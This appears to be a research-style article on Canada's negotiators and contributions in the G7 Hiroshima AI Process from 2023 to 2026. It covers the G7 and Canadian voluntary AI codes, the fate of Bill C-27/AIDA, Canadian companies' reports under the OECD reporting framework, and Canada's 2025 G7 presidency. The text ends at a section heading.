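# Canada's negotiators in the G7 Hiroshima AI Process, 2023–2025

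## Who negotiates for Canada on AI in the G7?

The Group of Seven (G7) is a forum in which the leaders and ministers of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States coordinate policy, with the European Union taking part. The presidency rotates yearly among the seven countries, and was held by Japan in 2023, Italy in 2024 and Canada in 2025. In a December 2025 release, *Canada opens G7 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting in Montréal*, the Canadian government described the G7 as "an informal grouping". Because the G7 is informal, with no founding treaty, legislature or court, its texts are not legally binding. An agreed text is a political promise among members, and a government that wants the promise to have legal force at home must legislate.

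The Hiroshima AI Process is the G7's work on advanced AI, chiefly the large general-purpose models behind tools such as ChatGPT. Leaders began it at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. By the end of October it had produced the Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems (the Guiding Principles) and a code of conduct (the G7 Code of Conduct), which sets out actions for developers to take. Both are voluntary. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), two legal scholars in Japan, treat the code as the flagship of the process.

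Canada had worked on international AI cooperation before the Hiroshima Process began. CAIDP, an AI policy research group, traces the G7's interest in AI to 2016, when Japan's communications minister proposed eight principles to her counterparts. Before the 2018 summit, Canada and France announced a joint undertaking that led to an international body, the Global Partnership on AI.

For the Hiroshima talks, Canada drew on Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department responsible for AI policy toward industry, and Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. The Privy Council Office, which serves the Prime Minister and cabinet, provided advice. Public records name the ministers, the leaders' representatives and one senior AI official, but no public list of the people who worked on the wording has been found.

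### How a G7 text is made

G7 ministers and leaders ordered the work before negotiators took it up. In April 2023, three Japanese ministers, Kono Taro, Matsumoto Takeaki and Nishimura Yasutoshi, chaired a meeting of the G7's digital and technology ministers (G7, 2023). In May, the leaders issued a communiqué that committed them to advancing international discussions on AI governance (G7, 2023). The Manila Bulletin's *G7 calls for 'responsible' use of generative AI* (2023) reported from the summit that they also decided to create a working group on questions ranging from copyright to disinformation.

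Officials then draft the text. The country that holds the presidency normally writes the first version and chairs the meetings of the digital and technology working group, attended by civil servants from each government. They send back changes, clear them with colleagues at home, and repeat the process until nobody objects. This private drafting is the stage when a delegation can get a clause added or removed.

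Ministers take over once officials have work to present. In the statement of 7 September 2023, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published, the digital ministers committed to develop guiding principles and a code "to be presented to leaders for discussion". Ministers can endorse a text in their own name, but a text that carries the leaders' authority has to go through the sherpas, who are the leaders' personal representatives. The sherpas negotiate what the leaders will say, including about their ministers' work.

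On 30 October 2023, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the Guiding Principles and the G7 Code of Conduct and instructed their ministers to continue the work. In response, the ministers endorsed a wider package, the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, on 1 December. The two documents contain the detailed provisions, while the leaders' statement gives them political backing. Digital officials probably did most of the bargaining over those provisions and sherpas comparatively little, though nobody has published the drafts that would prove it.

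The G7 can issue a joint statement only if every member agrees. At the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Alberta, it issued none on Ukraine. According to Global News, a senior Canadian official told reporters that the United States had wanted weaker language than the others proposed. Canada planned to put the stronger wording into a chair's statement, which the host can issue without consensus. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says the leaders did adopt a joint statement on AI for prosperity at the same summit.

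The consensus rule in principle gives a middle-sized country like Canada a veto. It also makes Canada's influence hard to trace, because the members' joint texts do not show who proposed which line.

### ISED, Global Affairs Canada and the Privy Council Office

ISED has the strongest documented connection to the digital ministers' work. In January 2024 its Strategic and Innovation Policy Sector prepared a note, *Update on the 2024 G7 Industry, Tech and Digital Track* (2024), for the deputy minister, the department's most senior civil servant. Officials from the same sector were defending the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), Canada's proposed AI law, before Parliament. Because one sector was handling the domestic bill and following the international talks, Canada had an obvious reason to want the two to be consistent.

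François-Philippe Champagne, Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, was responsible for AI in 2023. The Government of Canada release *Minister Champagne wraps up his participation at G7 meeting* (2024) records that he announced Canada's own voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023 and attended the digital ministers' meeting in Italy in March 2024. He was still responsible for AI in 2024, when ISED prepared *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage* (2024), a set of suggested answers for him to use in the House of Commons.

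By 2025, when Canada held the G7 presidency, the job had been split between two ministers. Evan Solomon became Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, while Mélanie Joly held the industry portfolio. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists them as co-hosts of the G7 ministers' meeting in Montréal on 8 and 9 December 2025.

Global Affairs Canada manages Canada's overall G7 relations, and in 2023 the sherpa held a senior post there. The department's authority over digital issues was less settled. The *Framework for Canada's International Engagement Strategy*, an undated internal government paper written after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, identified ten other federal bodies with mandates or expertise in digital technology, including ISED and the Privy Council Office. It proposed that Global Affairs Canada chair a meeting of deputy or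 assistant deputy ministers and build a dedicated team under a director general. It also proposed that the government "designate leads" on technology, which suggests that clear leads did not yet exist. The paper does not show whether the government carried out these proposals.

Outsiders saw a similar gap. In *GAC’s Role in Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making Governance*, two graduate students, Niazi and Okello (2023), urged the ministry to create an AI unit and appoint an AI envoy. Their short brief is more a set of recommendations than a study of how the ministry worked. They also thought Canada had had few international engagements on AI rules, which understates Canada's record, since it had helped start the Global Partnership on AI.

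AI was still one subject among many at the Privy Council Office in 2023. A week before the Hiroshima summit, the office's economic and regional policy staff sent the Prime Minister a note titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). On 21 May, the day the summit closed, the office had suggested answers for him on file, titled *Risks Due to Advanced AI Systems* (2023). These cited the government's own bill as its response to the risks. Neither document is a negotiating brief on the Hiroshima text.

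The Privy Council Office gained influence in the summer of 2024, when the sherpa moved there in June and the government created an AI Secretariat inside it in late July to coordinate AI work across departments. The secretariat's head, Mark Schaan, told a policy forum that November that he had found a "ridiculous amount of activity" on AI across the economy and government. In *The State of Digital Policy in Canada*, Schaan (2024) warned that Canada could lose its chance to lead if its efforts were uncoordinated. Asked for his plans in January 2025, he included support for Canada's G7 presidency (Global Government Forum, *Boosting productivity with AI*, 2025). The secretariat also supported the new AI minister in his first weeks, preparing a note for him in May 2025 about a meeting with a venture capital firm (*Meeting with Radical Ventures*, 2025).

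### The officials on the record

Schaan has the closest documented ties to the G7's AI work of any Canadian official. In October 2023 he was senior assistant deputy minister at ISED, in charge of its strategy and innovation policy sector. Hemmadi (2024), in *Innovation department's top AI official elevated to new role in Privy Council*, described him as the department's top official on AI. He became Deputy Secretary to the Cabinet (Artificial Intelligence) on 29 July 2024 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). According to his official biography, *Mark Schaan* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), the Prime Minister directed him in July 2025 to act as direct deputy to the AI minister, and he was appointed associate deputy minister at ISED that October. He still held that post in June 2026, when he accompanied Solomon to a hearing of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry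 and Technology (*Evidence, Number 045*, 2026).

He holds a doctorate in social policy from Oxford and has led reforms of telecommunications, intellectual property, bankruptcy and privacy rules. He specializes in the rules that govern markets, and AI is the latest of several fields he has worked in. This background matches the kind of text the G7 was writing.

Schaan gave his most useful public account of the G7 talks on 17 October 2023, before the Commons industry committee, which was studying Bill C-27, the bill that contained AIDA. Brian Masse, a New Democrat, asked about the Canadian voluntary code, and Schaan explained it by referring to the G7. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 089* (2023) records him calling Canada "very active" in the ministers' recommendation to leaders. He described what Canada had done but did not say that he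 had sat in the working group himself, and an official of his rank may well have directed the people who did.

The three colleagues were Samir Chhabra, director general of the marketplace framework policy branch; Runa Angus, a senior director in Schaan's sector; and Surdas Mohit, a director there. All three were there as witnesses on the bill. Chhabra answered questions about financial penalties, Angus dealt with privacy assessments and a person's right to have data deleted, and Mohit did not speak. No source found for this period puts any of them in the G7 talks. Some of them may have worked on the G7 texts, but that is a guess from their job titles.

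The sherpas are easier to identify, though the date of one handover is unclear. David Morrison had represented the Prime Minister in the G7 since 2018, through three successive posts listed on his biographical page (Prime Minister of Canada). In October 2022 he became deputy minister of foreign affairs, and the title announced for him did not include the sherpa's role (Prime Minister of Canada, 2022). His successor as sherpa was Cindy Termorshuizen, associate deputy minister of foreign affairs. Her page dates her time as sherpa from 2023 but gives no month (Prime Minister of Canada), so it is unclear from that page alone whether she or Morrison prepared the Hiroshima summit that May.

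Termorshuizen was sherpa throughout 2024. That June she left the foreign ministry to become Deputy Minister for the G7 Summit at the Privy Council Office, and she also took on the G20, the larger forum that includes China and India. She kept the G7 post into 2025, when Canada held the G7 presidency. The industry association TECHNATION introduced her by that title when she opened its meeting of technology associations from G7 members (*2025 TECH7 Summit*, 2025). Prime Minister Mark Carney has since returned the sherpa's role to Morrison (CSCB, *Prime Minister Carney announces changes in the senior ranks*).

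Both sherpas are foreign affairs generalists. Termorshuizen served in Beijing and Kabul and later ran international security policy, while Morrison spent years at the United Nations and in Canada's aid agency. Neither biography includes a post in AI policy, which suggests that they depended on ISED for the substance of a text about AI developers.

Below these ranks, no working-level negotiator at ISED or Global Affairs Canada is named in a public delegation list or in the government sources described here. The government's releases about G7 ministers' meetings identify ministers and press contacts. The internal Global Affairs Canada paper assigns work to units by acronym, without naming the people in them. The briefing note titles published on Canada's open government portal tend to identify an office but not its holder. One from August 2024, Pacific Economic Development Canada's *Meeting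 with Deputy Secretary to the Cabinet (Artificial Intelligence)* (2024), refers to Schaan's post without naming Schaan. The full text of ISED's January 2024 note on the G7 digital track may be the best lead. People in Canada can request such documents under the Access to Information Act, but officials may black out parts of them before release.

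## What did Canada contribute to the 2023 principles and code?

The clearest evidence of a Canadian contribution is from the start of the work, when the G7's digital ministers advised their leaders to take up generative AI. The evidence that Canada shaped the wording of the G7 principles and code is weaker. It consists of one official's testimony, a Canadian code with similar contents, and a sentence about staff training that appears almost word for word in both codes.

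### From Gunma to the December framework

The digital ministers met in Gunma, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. Mark Schaan of ISED later told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that they had recommended work on generative AI to their leaders (*Evidence*, 2023). He said the leaders responded at Hiroshima in May by asking the ministers for work on principles and "potential work on a code of conduct".

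In July and August the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that had adopted AI principles in 2019, used input from the Hiroshima working group to draft a report for the G7 on the risks and opportunities of generative AI. G7 members' main concerns included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness and security. Each government could raise concerns before anyone published draft principles, but the ministers' summary of the report does not link any concern to a particular country.

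The first public draft came on 7 September, when the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) met online and listed ten one-line principles that the final text "could include". Among other things, developers were to take safety measures before release, report what their models could and could not do, invest in security and help users identify AI-generated content. The ministers put off copyright and data protection but promised to keep considering them.

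By 30 October, when the G7 leaders (2023) welcomed the finished texts, the ten principles had become eleven, with a new one on training data, personal data and intellectual property. Negotiators had also changed the original ten. The September draft dealt with safety measures before release, while the October text covers the whole life of a system and adds incident reporting to information sharing. Other changes softened the text. Developers need to mark AI-generated content only where this is "technically feasible", and "alignment with" international technical standards became adoption "where appropriate". Any delegation could have asked for any of these edits.

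The larger addition in October was the G7 Code of Conduct, which restates the eleven principles as actions and explains what each involves. The leaders called on developers to commit to it.

On 1 December, the G7 ministers (2023) endorsed a wider framework that combined the OECD report, the principles, the code and a set of joint projects, such as a competition for ideas to counter disinformation. They extended the eleven principles, where relevant, from developers to everyone who deploys or uses advanced AI, and specified that this included users of open-source systems. They added a twelfth principle, on digital literacy and cooperation against new risks. Their 2024 work plan included winning support from other governments and proposing ways to monitor whether companies followed the code.

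### What the code expects of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. It has no test for which systems qualify. Habuka and Socol de la Osa consider this a weakness because regulators could use computing power, the size of the training data or several other measures, and each would cover different companies.

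They sort the eleven actions into three groups, the largest of which is risk management. Developers should test their systems before and after release, using methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The dangers include help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Developers should also watch for misuse after release, publish their risk policies, mark AI-generated content and take care over training data. They should protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from outside hackers and their own staff.

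The second group concerns openness. Developers should publish a report on each significant new release, covering its safety evaluations, limits and red-teaming results. They should also share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other companies, governments and researchers.

The remaining actions are meant to benefit society. They include safety research, work on problems such as climate change and health, and help with international technical standards.

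Much of this comes with qualifiers such as "as appropriate". The code rules out systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it sets no threshold for "substantial". Two developers could get the same worrying test result, make opposite decisions about release, and both claim to have followed the code.

The code also gives governments freedom, providing that "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions". In September the ministers had been more explicit, listing legal frameworks, voluntary commitments and combinations of the two. The clause let the European Union, which was writing a binding AI Act, agree to the same text as Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which preferred lighter rules. It also suited Canada, which had a bill before Parliament and was preparing a voluntary code to use in the meantime.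 Since every member gained something from the clause, Canada's interest in it does not show that Canada proposed it.

### Schaan's account

On 17 October 2023, thirteen days before the leaders adopted the texts, Schaan testified to MPs that Canada had been "very active in the development of the actual recommendation from ministers". In context, he most likely meant the recommendation made at Gunma. That would give Canada some credit for getting the subject onto the leaders' agenda, but it would not show that Canada wrote part of the code. He also said that Canada wanted to add value to the discussion of the principles and the code, but he gave no example of a Canadian proposal.

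Schaan said the purpose of the talks was G7 cooperation on "guiding principles and foundational elements", which each member would then implement in its own system. His examples were the AI Act in the EU, AIDA in Canada, and, in the United States, the promises that the White House had obtained from AI companies and an executive order then expected. When Brian Masse compared the effort to international agreements on human cloning, Schaan answered that AI models and data cross borders, so national rules have to work together.

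He was answering a question about a Canadian government initiative, and the MPs had spent most of the meeting arguing over his minister's handling of Bill C-27, so as an official he had reason to present Canada's role favourably. He also had good access to the facts, and nothing published contradicts him.

Independent sources only partly support Canada's account of its contribution. In August 2023, Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Ottawa developing voluntary guardrails for safety, transparency in generative AI* that ISED officials had taken part in G7 discussions on regulating generative AI, which confirms their presence. A consultation paper that ISED circulated that month, obtained by Hemmadi, described the planned Canadian code as a way to "reinforce Canada's contributions to active international deliberations", but this is also Canada's own description. In their December statement, the G7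 ministers acknowledged the OECD's report and thanked the people consulted around the world, without singling out any member. No public statement from another G7 government or the OECD has been found that credits Canada with the Gunma recommendation or with a clause in the code.

### The Canadian voluntary code beside the G7 code

ISED was writing its own code during the G7 talks. Its August consultation paper listed 13 possible commitments. According to the OECD's database entry on the code, *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2026), 92 respondents gave their views by mid-September, in writing, at round tables or in separate meetings. Champagne, the innovation minister, announced the code in Montréal on 27 September, almost three weeks after the G7 ministers published their ten draft principles.

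The code has eighteen measures under six headings: accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and robustness (ISED, 2023). It distinguishes developers, who build a system, from managers, who run it, and systems available to the public from all others. By June 2026 the code had 46 signatories, including the Toronto model developer Cohere, the bank CIBC and the research institute Mila. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were not among them, although the G7 code is aimed at companies like these.

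The two codes are similar but not identical on labelling AI-generated content. Suppose a Toronto company builds an image generator and opens it to the public, and a retailer uses another of the company's models to run a customer-service chatbot. Under the Canadian code, the company has to provide a free and reliable way to detect images made by its system, such as a watermark. This measure would not apply if the company offered the generator only to a few business clients. The retailer counts as a manager under the code, and has to tell customers clearly that the chatbot is an AI system if they could mistake it for a person.

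Under the G7 code, the company should, where feasible, attach information to each image showing which service or model created it. This information need not identify the user. The company should also try to build tools that let people check whether an image came from its system, and the code encourages it to use labels or disclaimers so that people know when they are dealing with an AI. The retailer has no separate duty under the code because the G7 wrote it for developers. In December, however, the ministers extended the broader principles to companies like the retailer, "when and as relevant and appropriate".

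The two codes have the same aim and both include watermarking. The Canadian code is more specific about who must act, and the G7 code is more specific about what the hidden information should contain. Even if Canada supplied the idea of labelling to the G7, its negotiators did not get the Canadian division of duties into the final code.

The Canadian and G7 codes match more closely on risk management. Both have a nearly identical sentence calling for internal rules and instruction so that "staff are familiar with their duties and the organization's risk management practices". The September list of G7 principles has no similar sentence. The Canadian code came out a month before the G7 one, so Canada may have proposed the sentence.

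That may be what happened, but other explanations fit the same dates. Canadian officials could have copied the sentence from an unpublished G7 draft, since the working group had been active all summer, or both sets of drafters could have used a third document. ISED has also edited its page since 2023, so the current text may not match the first version. A dated G7 draft with the members' comments would settle the question, but no such draft is public.

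The broader ideas in the Canadian and G7 codes may share an American source. In July 2023, seven American technology companies agreed with the White House on eight measures, many of which Hemmadi found similar to Ottawa's draft. Inflection's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, a statement by an American AI developer, described the G7 code as building on those commitments. Schaan called the United States an "early mover". A later change to the Canadian code also suggests American influence. In August, Ottawa's draft lacked the independent pre-launch testing included in the American commitments, but ISED's code now includes third-party audits before the release of public systems. The American example may have prompted the change, or the Canadians ISED consulted may have asked for it.

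Canada also took part in a separate effort with the United States and the European Union. In late May 2023, just before a meeting of the EU-US trade and technology council, Margrethe Vestager, a senior member of the European Commission, disclosed that the two were working on a voluntary AI code. A month later, Champagne told a conference in Toronto that "Canada is in the drafting" of this code, as Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Canada part of U.S.-EU effort to draft voluntary AI code*. Ideas could easily have passed between this project and the G7 talks, because the United States and the EU took part in both. But Champagne's remark was about the transatlantic code, so it is not evidence that Canada drafted any of the G7 code.

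Ottawa made a more modest claim after the leaders had adopted the G7 texts. The Government of Canada's release of 3 November, *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023), described Canada's approach as "broadly aligned" with the Guiding Principles and the G7 Code of Conduct. It said the same of the American executive order, which was not Canada's work, so the phrase does not imply that Canada helped write the G7 texts.

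### AIDA and the plan for legal force

The Canadian code was meant to be temporary. Schaan told MPs it was "not regulation" and would not become regulation, but was a bridge until rules were in place. Those rules were to come from AIDA, a bill the government had introduced in June 2022. It would have placed duties on people who develop or deploy "high-impact systems", but left the definition of these systems and the measures they required to later regulations. Hemmadi reported that those regulations would take at least two years after the bill became law.

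As first written, the bill had no specific provisions for models like ChatGPT. Champagne told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in September 2023 that the government would add obligations specific to these general-purpose systems and bring the bill closer to the EU's AI Act. With this amendment, AIDA would have specifically addressed the systems the G7 was discussing. Rick Perkins, a Conservative MP, objected that the minister had described his changes in a letter but had not supplied the legal text. On 17 October the committee ordered the government to produce its draft amendments on privacy within three days, but the order did not cover the AI amendments.

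Red-teaming illustrates how the plan could have worked. The G7 code recommends it as one method of testing, and the Canadian code commits its signatories to it. If AIDA had come into force, the government could have required similar tests of general-purpose systems by regulation, with an AI and data commissioner to oversee compliance. A developer that had signed the voluntary code would already have been doing the tests. Schaan made this point to the committee, saying that the code used the same general headings as the government's companion document on AIDA. Habuka and Socol de la Osa also thought that AIDA could turn the G7's principles into enforceable rules.

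The bill was dead by the time their article appeared in February 2025. Parliament had been prorogued in January, which ended every government bill that had not passed. The AI Governance Tracker's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management*, an online timeline of AI policy, lists the voluntary code as the main federal instrument for AI accountability after that. In 2023, ISED had called the code a "critical bridge" to the coming law, as quoted in Insurance Portal's *Canadian artificial intelligence code of conduct is voluntary says minister*. An OECD entry from July 2025, *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management*, still has the original wording, under which firms were to apply the measures "in advance of binding regulation" under AIDA, but ISED's current page no longer mentions the act.

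Canada did not break any G7 commitment when it lost the bill, because the jurisdiction clause lets a member rely on voluntary measures. But it lost the route Schaan had described for turning shared principles into national law. Existing statutes, such as the federal privacy act, still applied to AI companies, but a signatory that stopped watermarking its images would break a public promise without facing a penalty under the code.

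Parts of the plan returned in 2026 in separate bills. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, would impose a duty to act responsibly on companies behind AI chatbots (Ridder 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). It would also require labels on synthetic content, which would make a version of the G7's labelling action compulsory in Canada. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues that this duty would not fully deal with misleading synthetic content (2026, *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*). The government has also proposed a digital regulator that could fine companies up to $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, but the legislation had yet to pass as of September (McLauchlan 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*). Geist wants Parliament to go further and make AI companies publish their safety policies,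 which the G7 code has called for on a voluntary basis since 2023.

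## What part did Canada play in the OECD reporting framework?

As a G7 member, Canada joined in asking the OECD for a way to monitor the G7 Code of Conduct, but the published accounts do not credit Canadian officials with any feature of the resulting Reporting Framework. Five Canadian companies have filed reports under it, beginning with the telecommunications company TELUS in April 2025.

### Italy's request to the OECD

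In 2023 a developer could endorse the G7 Code of Conduct and do nothing more. Nobody collected evidence of what companies did afterwards, so governments could not tell whether the code had changed anything. In December 2023 the G7 digital ministers promised to propose ways of monitoring it. *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, an annex to their March 2024 declaration in Trento, Italy, gave two reasons for monitoring: to encourage accountability and to "understand the impact and effectiveness of the Code of Conduct".

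The G7's digital and technology working group, chaired by Italy, asked the OECD to design the reporting framework, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The leaders backed the plan at their Apulia summit in June. A task force of 17 organizations advised on the draft. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its members, along with one Canadian company, the software firm OpenText.

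Twenty organizations in ten countries, including Canada, tested the draft between 19 July (9 July in Italy's overview) and 6 September 2024. The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) records their complaints. Fourteen wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions, twelve wanted clearer instructions, and nine asked what terms such as "unreasonable risks" meant. Four worried about revealing commercial secrets. The G7 members had decided to keep the pilot answers confidential so that participants would be frank.

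The G7's ministers discussed the results at Cernobbio on 15 October. When the OECD (2024) announced the pilot, it hoped to launch a final version that year, but the Reporting Framework opened about five weeks late, on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies, none of them Canadian, had already pledged to complete it, and the OECD (2025) asked for first reports by 15 April.

### From questionnaire to published report

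The first version of the framework had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a review by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Companies described how they identify risks, manage and secure their systems, inform the public, assign responsibility, label AI-generated content, fund safety research and try to benefit society. They wrote most answers in their own words, with no page limit. Any organization that develops or deploys advanced AI could take part if it was based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI or another country that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation.

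A company must answer every question and attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the company is in an eligible country, no answer is missing and the links work. They do not "assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They may ask for supporting information, which stays private. The OECD publishes the full report and lists the company, with its logo, under a brand created for the process. The listing is not an endorsement or a certificate of compliance.

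A company must report at least once every 12 months to stay on the list. The OECD can also remove a company that acts contrary to its report or knowingly gives false information. Since the staff do not check the answers, they would probably learn of such a case from a journalist, a rival or an employee.

TELUS's first report shows that a company can leave out a lot and still have its report published by the OECD. One question has five parts, covering matters such as protecting unreleased model weights and detecting insider threats. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), TELUS answered all five with a single paragraph about building security into projects from the start, without mentioning model weights or insiders. TELUS was more specific about testing. It described "purple teaming", in which staff from different parts of the company try to make a generative AI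 system fail, report the weaknesses to its developers and test again after the fixes.

### What the first reports showed

The OECD had published 19 reports by early May 2025 and 25 by the end of the year. Its analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 of them, although the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* later gave the number as 25.

Large technology firms described the most advanced methods, especially for risks to society as a whole. Some developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Companies selling to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those selling to other businesses mostly put the information in contracts. Most organizations told users when AI was involved, but few besides some large firms used watermarks or similar technical markers, according to the OECD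 (2025). The G7 and Canadian codes both call for such tools, so this was a gap in practice as well as in reporting. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* notes that several participants also found the exercise useful internally because it made their technical, legal and executive staff agree on who was responsible for what.

All of these findings rest on what companies chose to write about themselves. Bogen and colleagues, who read the first 24 reports, found that most companies did not clearly separate measures already in use from planned ones. Companies described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores. Thirteen wrote about company-wide policy, ten also covered particular models, and one focused on its models, which makes the reports hard to compare. The reports put companies' claims on the record, so customers and critics can hold companies to them. They are much less useful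 for the ministers' other aim at Trento, which was to learn what effect the code has had.

### The Canadian companies

| Company | Task force, 2024 | Pilot, 2024 | First version, 2025 | Version 2.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TELUS | No | Yes, by its own account | Yes | Yes |
| TELUS Digital | No | Not public | Yes | No |
| OpenText | Yes | Not public | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Not public | No | Yes |
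| League | No | Not public | No | Yes |

The last two columns are based on the OECD's list of reports as of the end of November 2026. The OECD named the countries in the 2024 pilot but not the participants, so the source for TELUS's participation is the company's own announcement, *Advancing trustworthy AI globally* (2025). Other Canadian organizations may have taken part without announcing it.

TELUS also called itself the first Canadian organization to commit to the Reporting Framework. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* supports this, as TELUS is the only Canadian name among the 19 it lists. The company wrote that it was invited to contribute after the G7 began its work in 2023, but did not say who invited it. The invitation could have come from Ottawa or the OECD.

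TELUS Digital, an affiliate that provides outsourced customer and technology services, followed in May 2025. Its report runs to 43 pages, the second longest of the first 24, after Microsoft's, according to the list that Bogen and colleagues compiled. Yet the company marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Much of the rest concerns ordinary information security. In one answer in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company oddly wrote that it "appears to have a comprehensive approach" to risk.

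OpenText helped shape the questions but, like most of the 17 task force members, did not answer them in the first round. On 29 May 2026, OpenText (2026) announced that it was joining and presented this as an extension of its earlier signature of the Canadian voluntary code. TELUS had mentioned its own signature in 2025. These statements are the most direct link between Canada's code and the G7 scheme, though the companies themselves made the connection.

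On 2 October 2026, nearly twenty months after the framework's launch, the OECD published Cohere's report. It was the first from a Canadian company that specializes in building large models. Of the Canadian reports, it matters most for the code's purpose because Cohere builds its own advanced models. The OECD published reports from OpenText and League, a health technology company, on the same day.

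Canada's share of the reports remains modest, at two of the 25 under the framework's first version and four of the 35 that the OECD has published since October 2026. Japan had nine and then eight, and the United States had seven each time. France went from none to ten in the year it held the G7 presidency. The only Canadian reports from Canada's own presidency year were the two from TELUS, both before the Kananaskis summit. The list does not include companies' reasons for joining, so it cannot show whether French officials recruited harder than Canadian ones.

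### The Canadian government's share

Canada was a member of the working group that requested the Reporting Framework and oversaw the draft, so its officials could comment at each stage. Italy chaired the group and made the code's adoption a priority of its presidency. The OECD ran the pilot and now publishes the reports.

Japan led the effort to win wider support. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for governments that support the principles. The group had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. A companion body for companies and other organizations had 38 members, including the Montréal research institute Mila.

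The Canadian government has no documented contribution of its own to the Reporting Framework. In its release on the March 2024 ministers' meeting in Italy, the government reported that Champagne had called trust the key to adopting new technologies. The release covers semiconductors and AI for smaller businesses but does not mention monitoring the code, which the ministers had just agreed to do. Canadian officials may still have proposed questions or changes in private.

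Canada chaired the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Montréal in December 2025. The ministers recognized the role of the Reporting Framework and, according to CAIDP, asked the OECD to make the published reports easier for users to understand. No public record shows which member proposed that request.

### The June 2025 proposals and version 2.0

Some Canadian researchers wanted the government to be more ambitious. *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025), published two days before the Kananaskis summit opened, urged Canada to use its presidency to strengthen the Reporting Framework. Da Mota and Hall worked at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, and Osborne at the Canadian SHIELD Institute.

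They wanted the G7 to press governments to make reporting compulsory, either by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding. Countries that preferred their own questionnaires could make them compatible with the OECD's. They also proposed a council of members from different sectors to assess the reports, publish the best practices and recommend changes to the code. They pointed out that under the existing rules, a company could submit false information or describe poor safety practices and still appear under the brand.

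The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026 in Paris, during France's presidency, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries. More than 50 organizations had pledged to use it, including TELUS, Cohere and OpenText, according to the OECD (2026). Companies now identify themselves as model developers, application developers or deployers, so they can focus on the questions relevant to their role. Many questions have tick boxes followed by space for an explanation. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* also has new questions on AI agents, which can plan and act with some independence. A company that builds agents reports, for example, whether it limits the tools they can use and whether a person can interrupt them.

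Version 2.0 adopted neither of the main proposals. Reporting is still voluntary, though only governments could have made it compulsory. There is no assessment council, and the OECD still does not review or verify what companies submit. It does plan to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026, which would cover the council's task of collecting good practices but not its task of judging companies. Respondents can now indicate whether outside experts or a national AI safety institute took part in their testing, which gives readers something specific to follow up.

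The OECD found that companies in the first round strongly opposed any ranking of reports because it could penalize honest companies and discourage others from joining. The objection has some force while participation is voluntary, since a company that expects a bad mark can stay away. It would be weaker if reporting were compulsory, so outside judgment and compulsory reporting work better together.

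Version 2.0 helps small and medium-sized firms, which Canada's presidency had also tried to help with an AI adoption toolkit issued in Montréal in December 2025. The redesign has a documented explanation that does not depend on Canada, although the dates might suggest Canadian influence. Participants in the first round had asked for simpler forms and separate tracks for different roles, and the OECD published those requests in 2025. Bogen and colleagues made similar recommendations in January 2026, after hearing that small firms in particular might lack the staff and policy knowledge to complete a report. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers had already agreed to support small firms' use of AI.

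## What did Canada do about AI as G7 president in 2025?

Canada used its G7 presidency to promote the adoption of AI, above all by governments and small firms, and largely did not address the dangers of the most advanced models. The Hiroshima AI Process stayed on the agenda, mainly as a way to help customers trust AI products. In 2026, when France held the presidency, Canada's ministers returned to the subject of safety and called for an international body to evaluate models before release.

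### The Kananaskis statement

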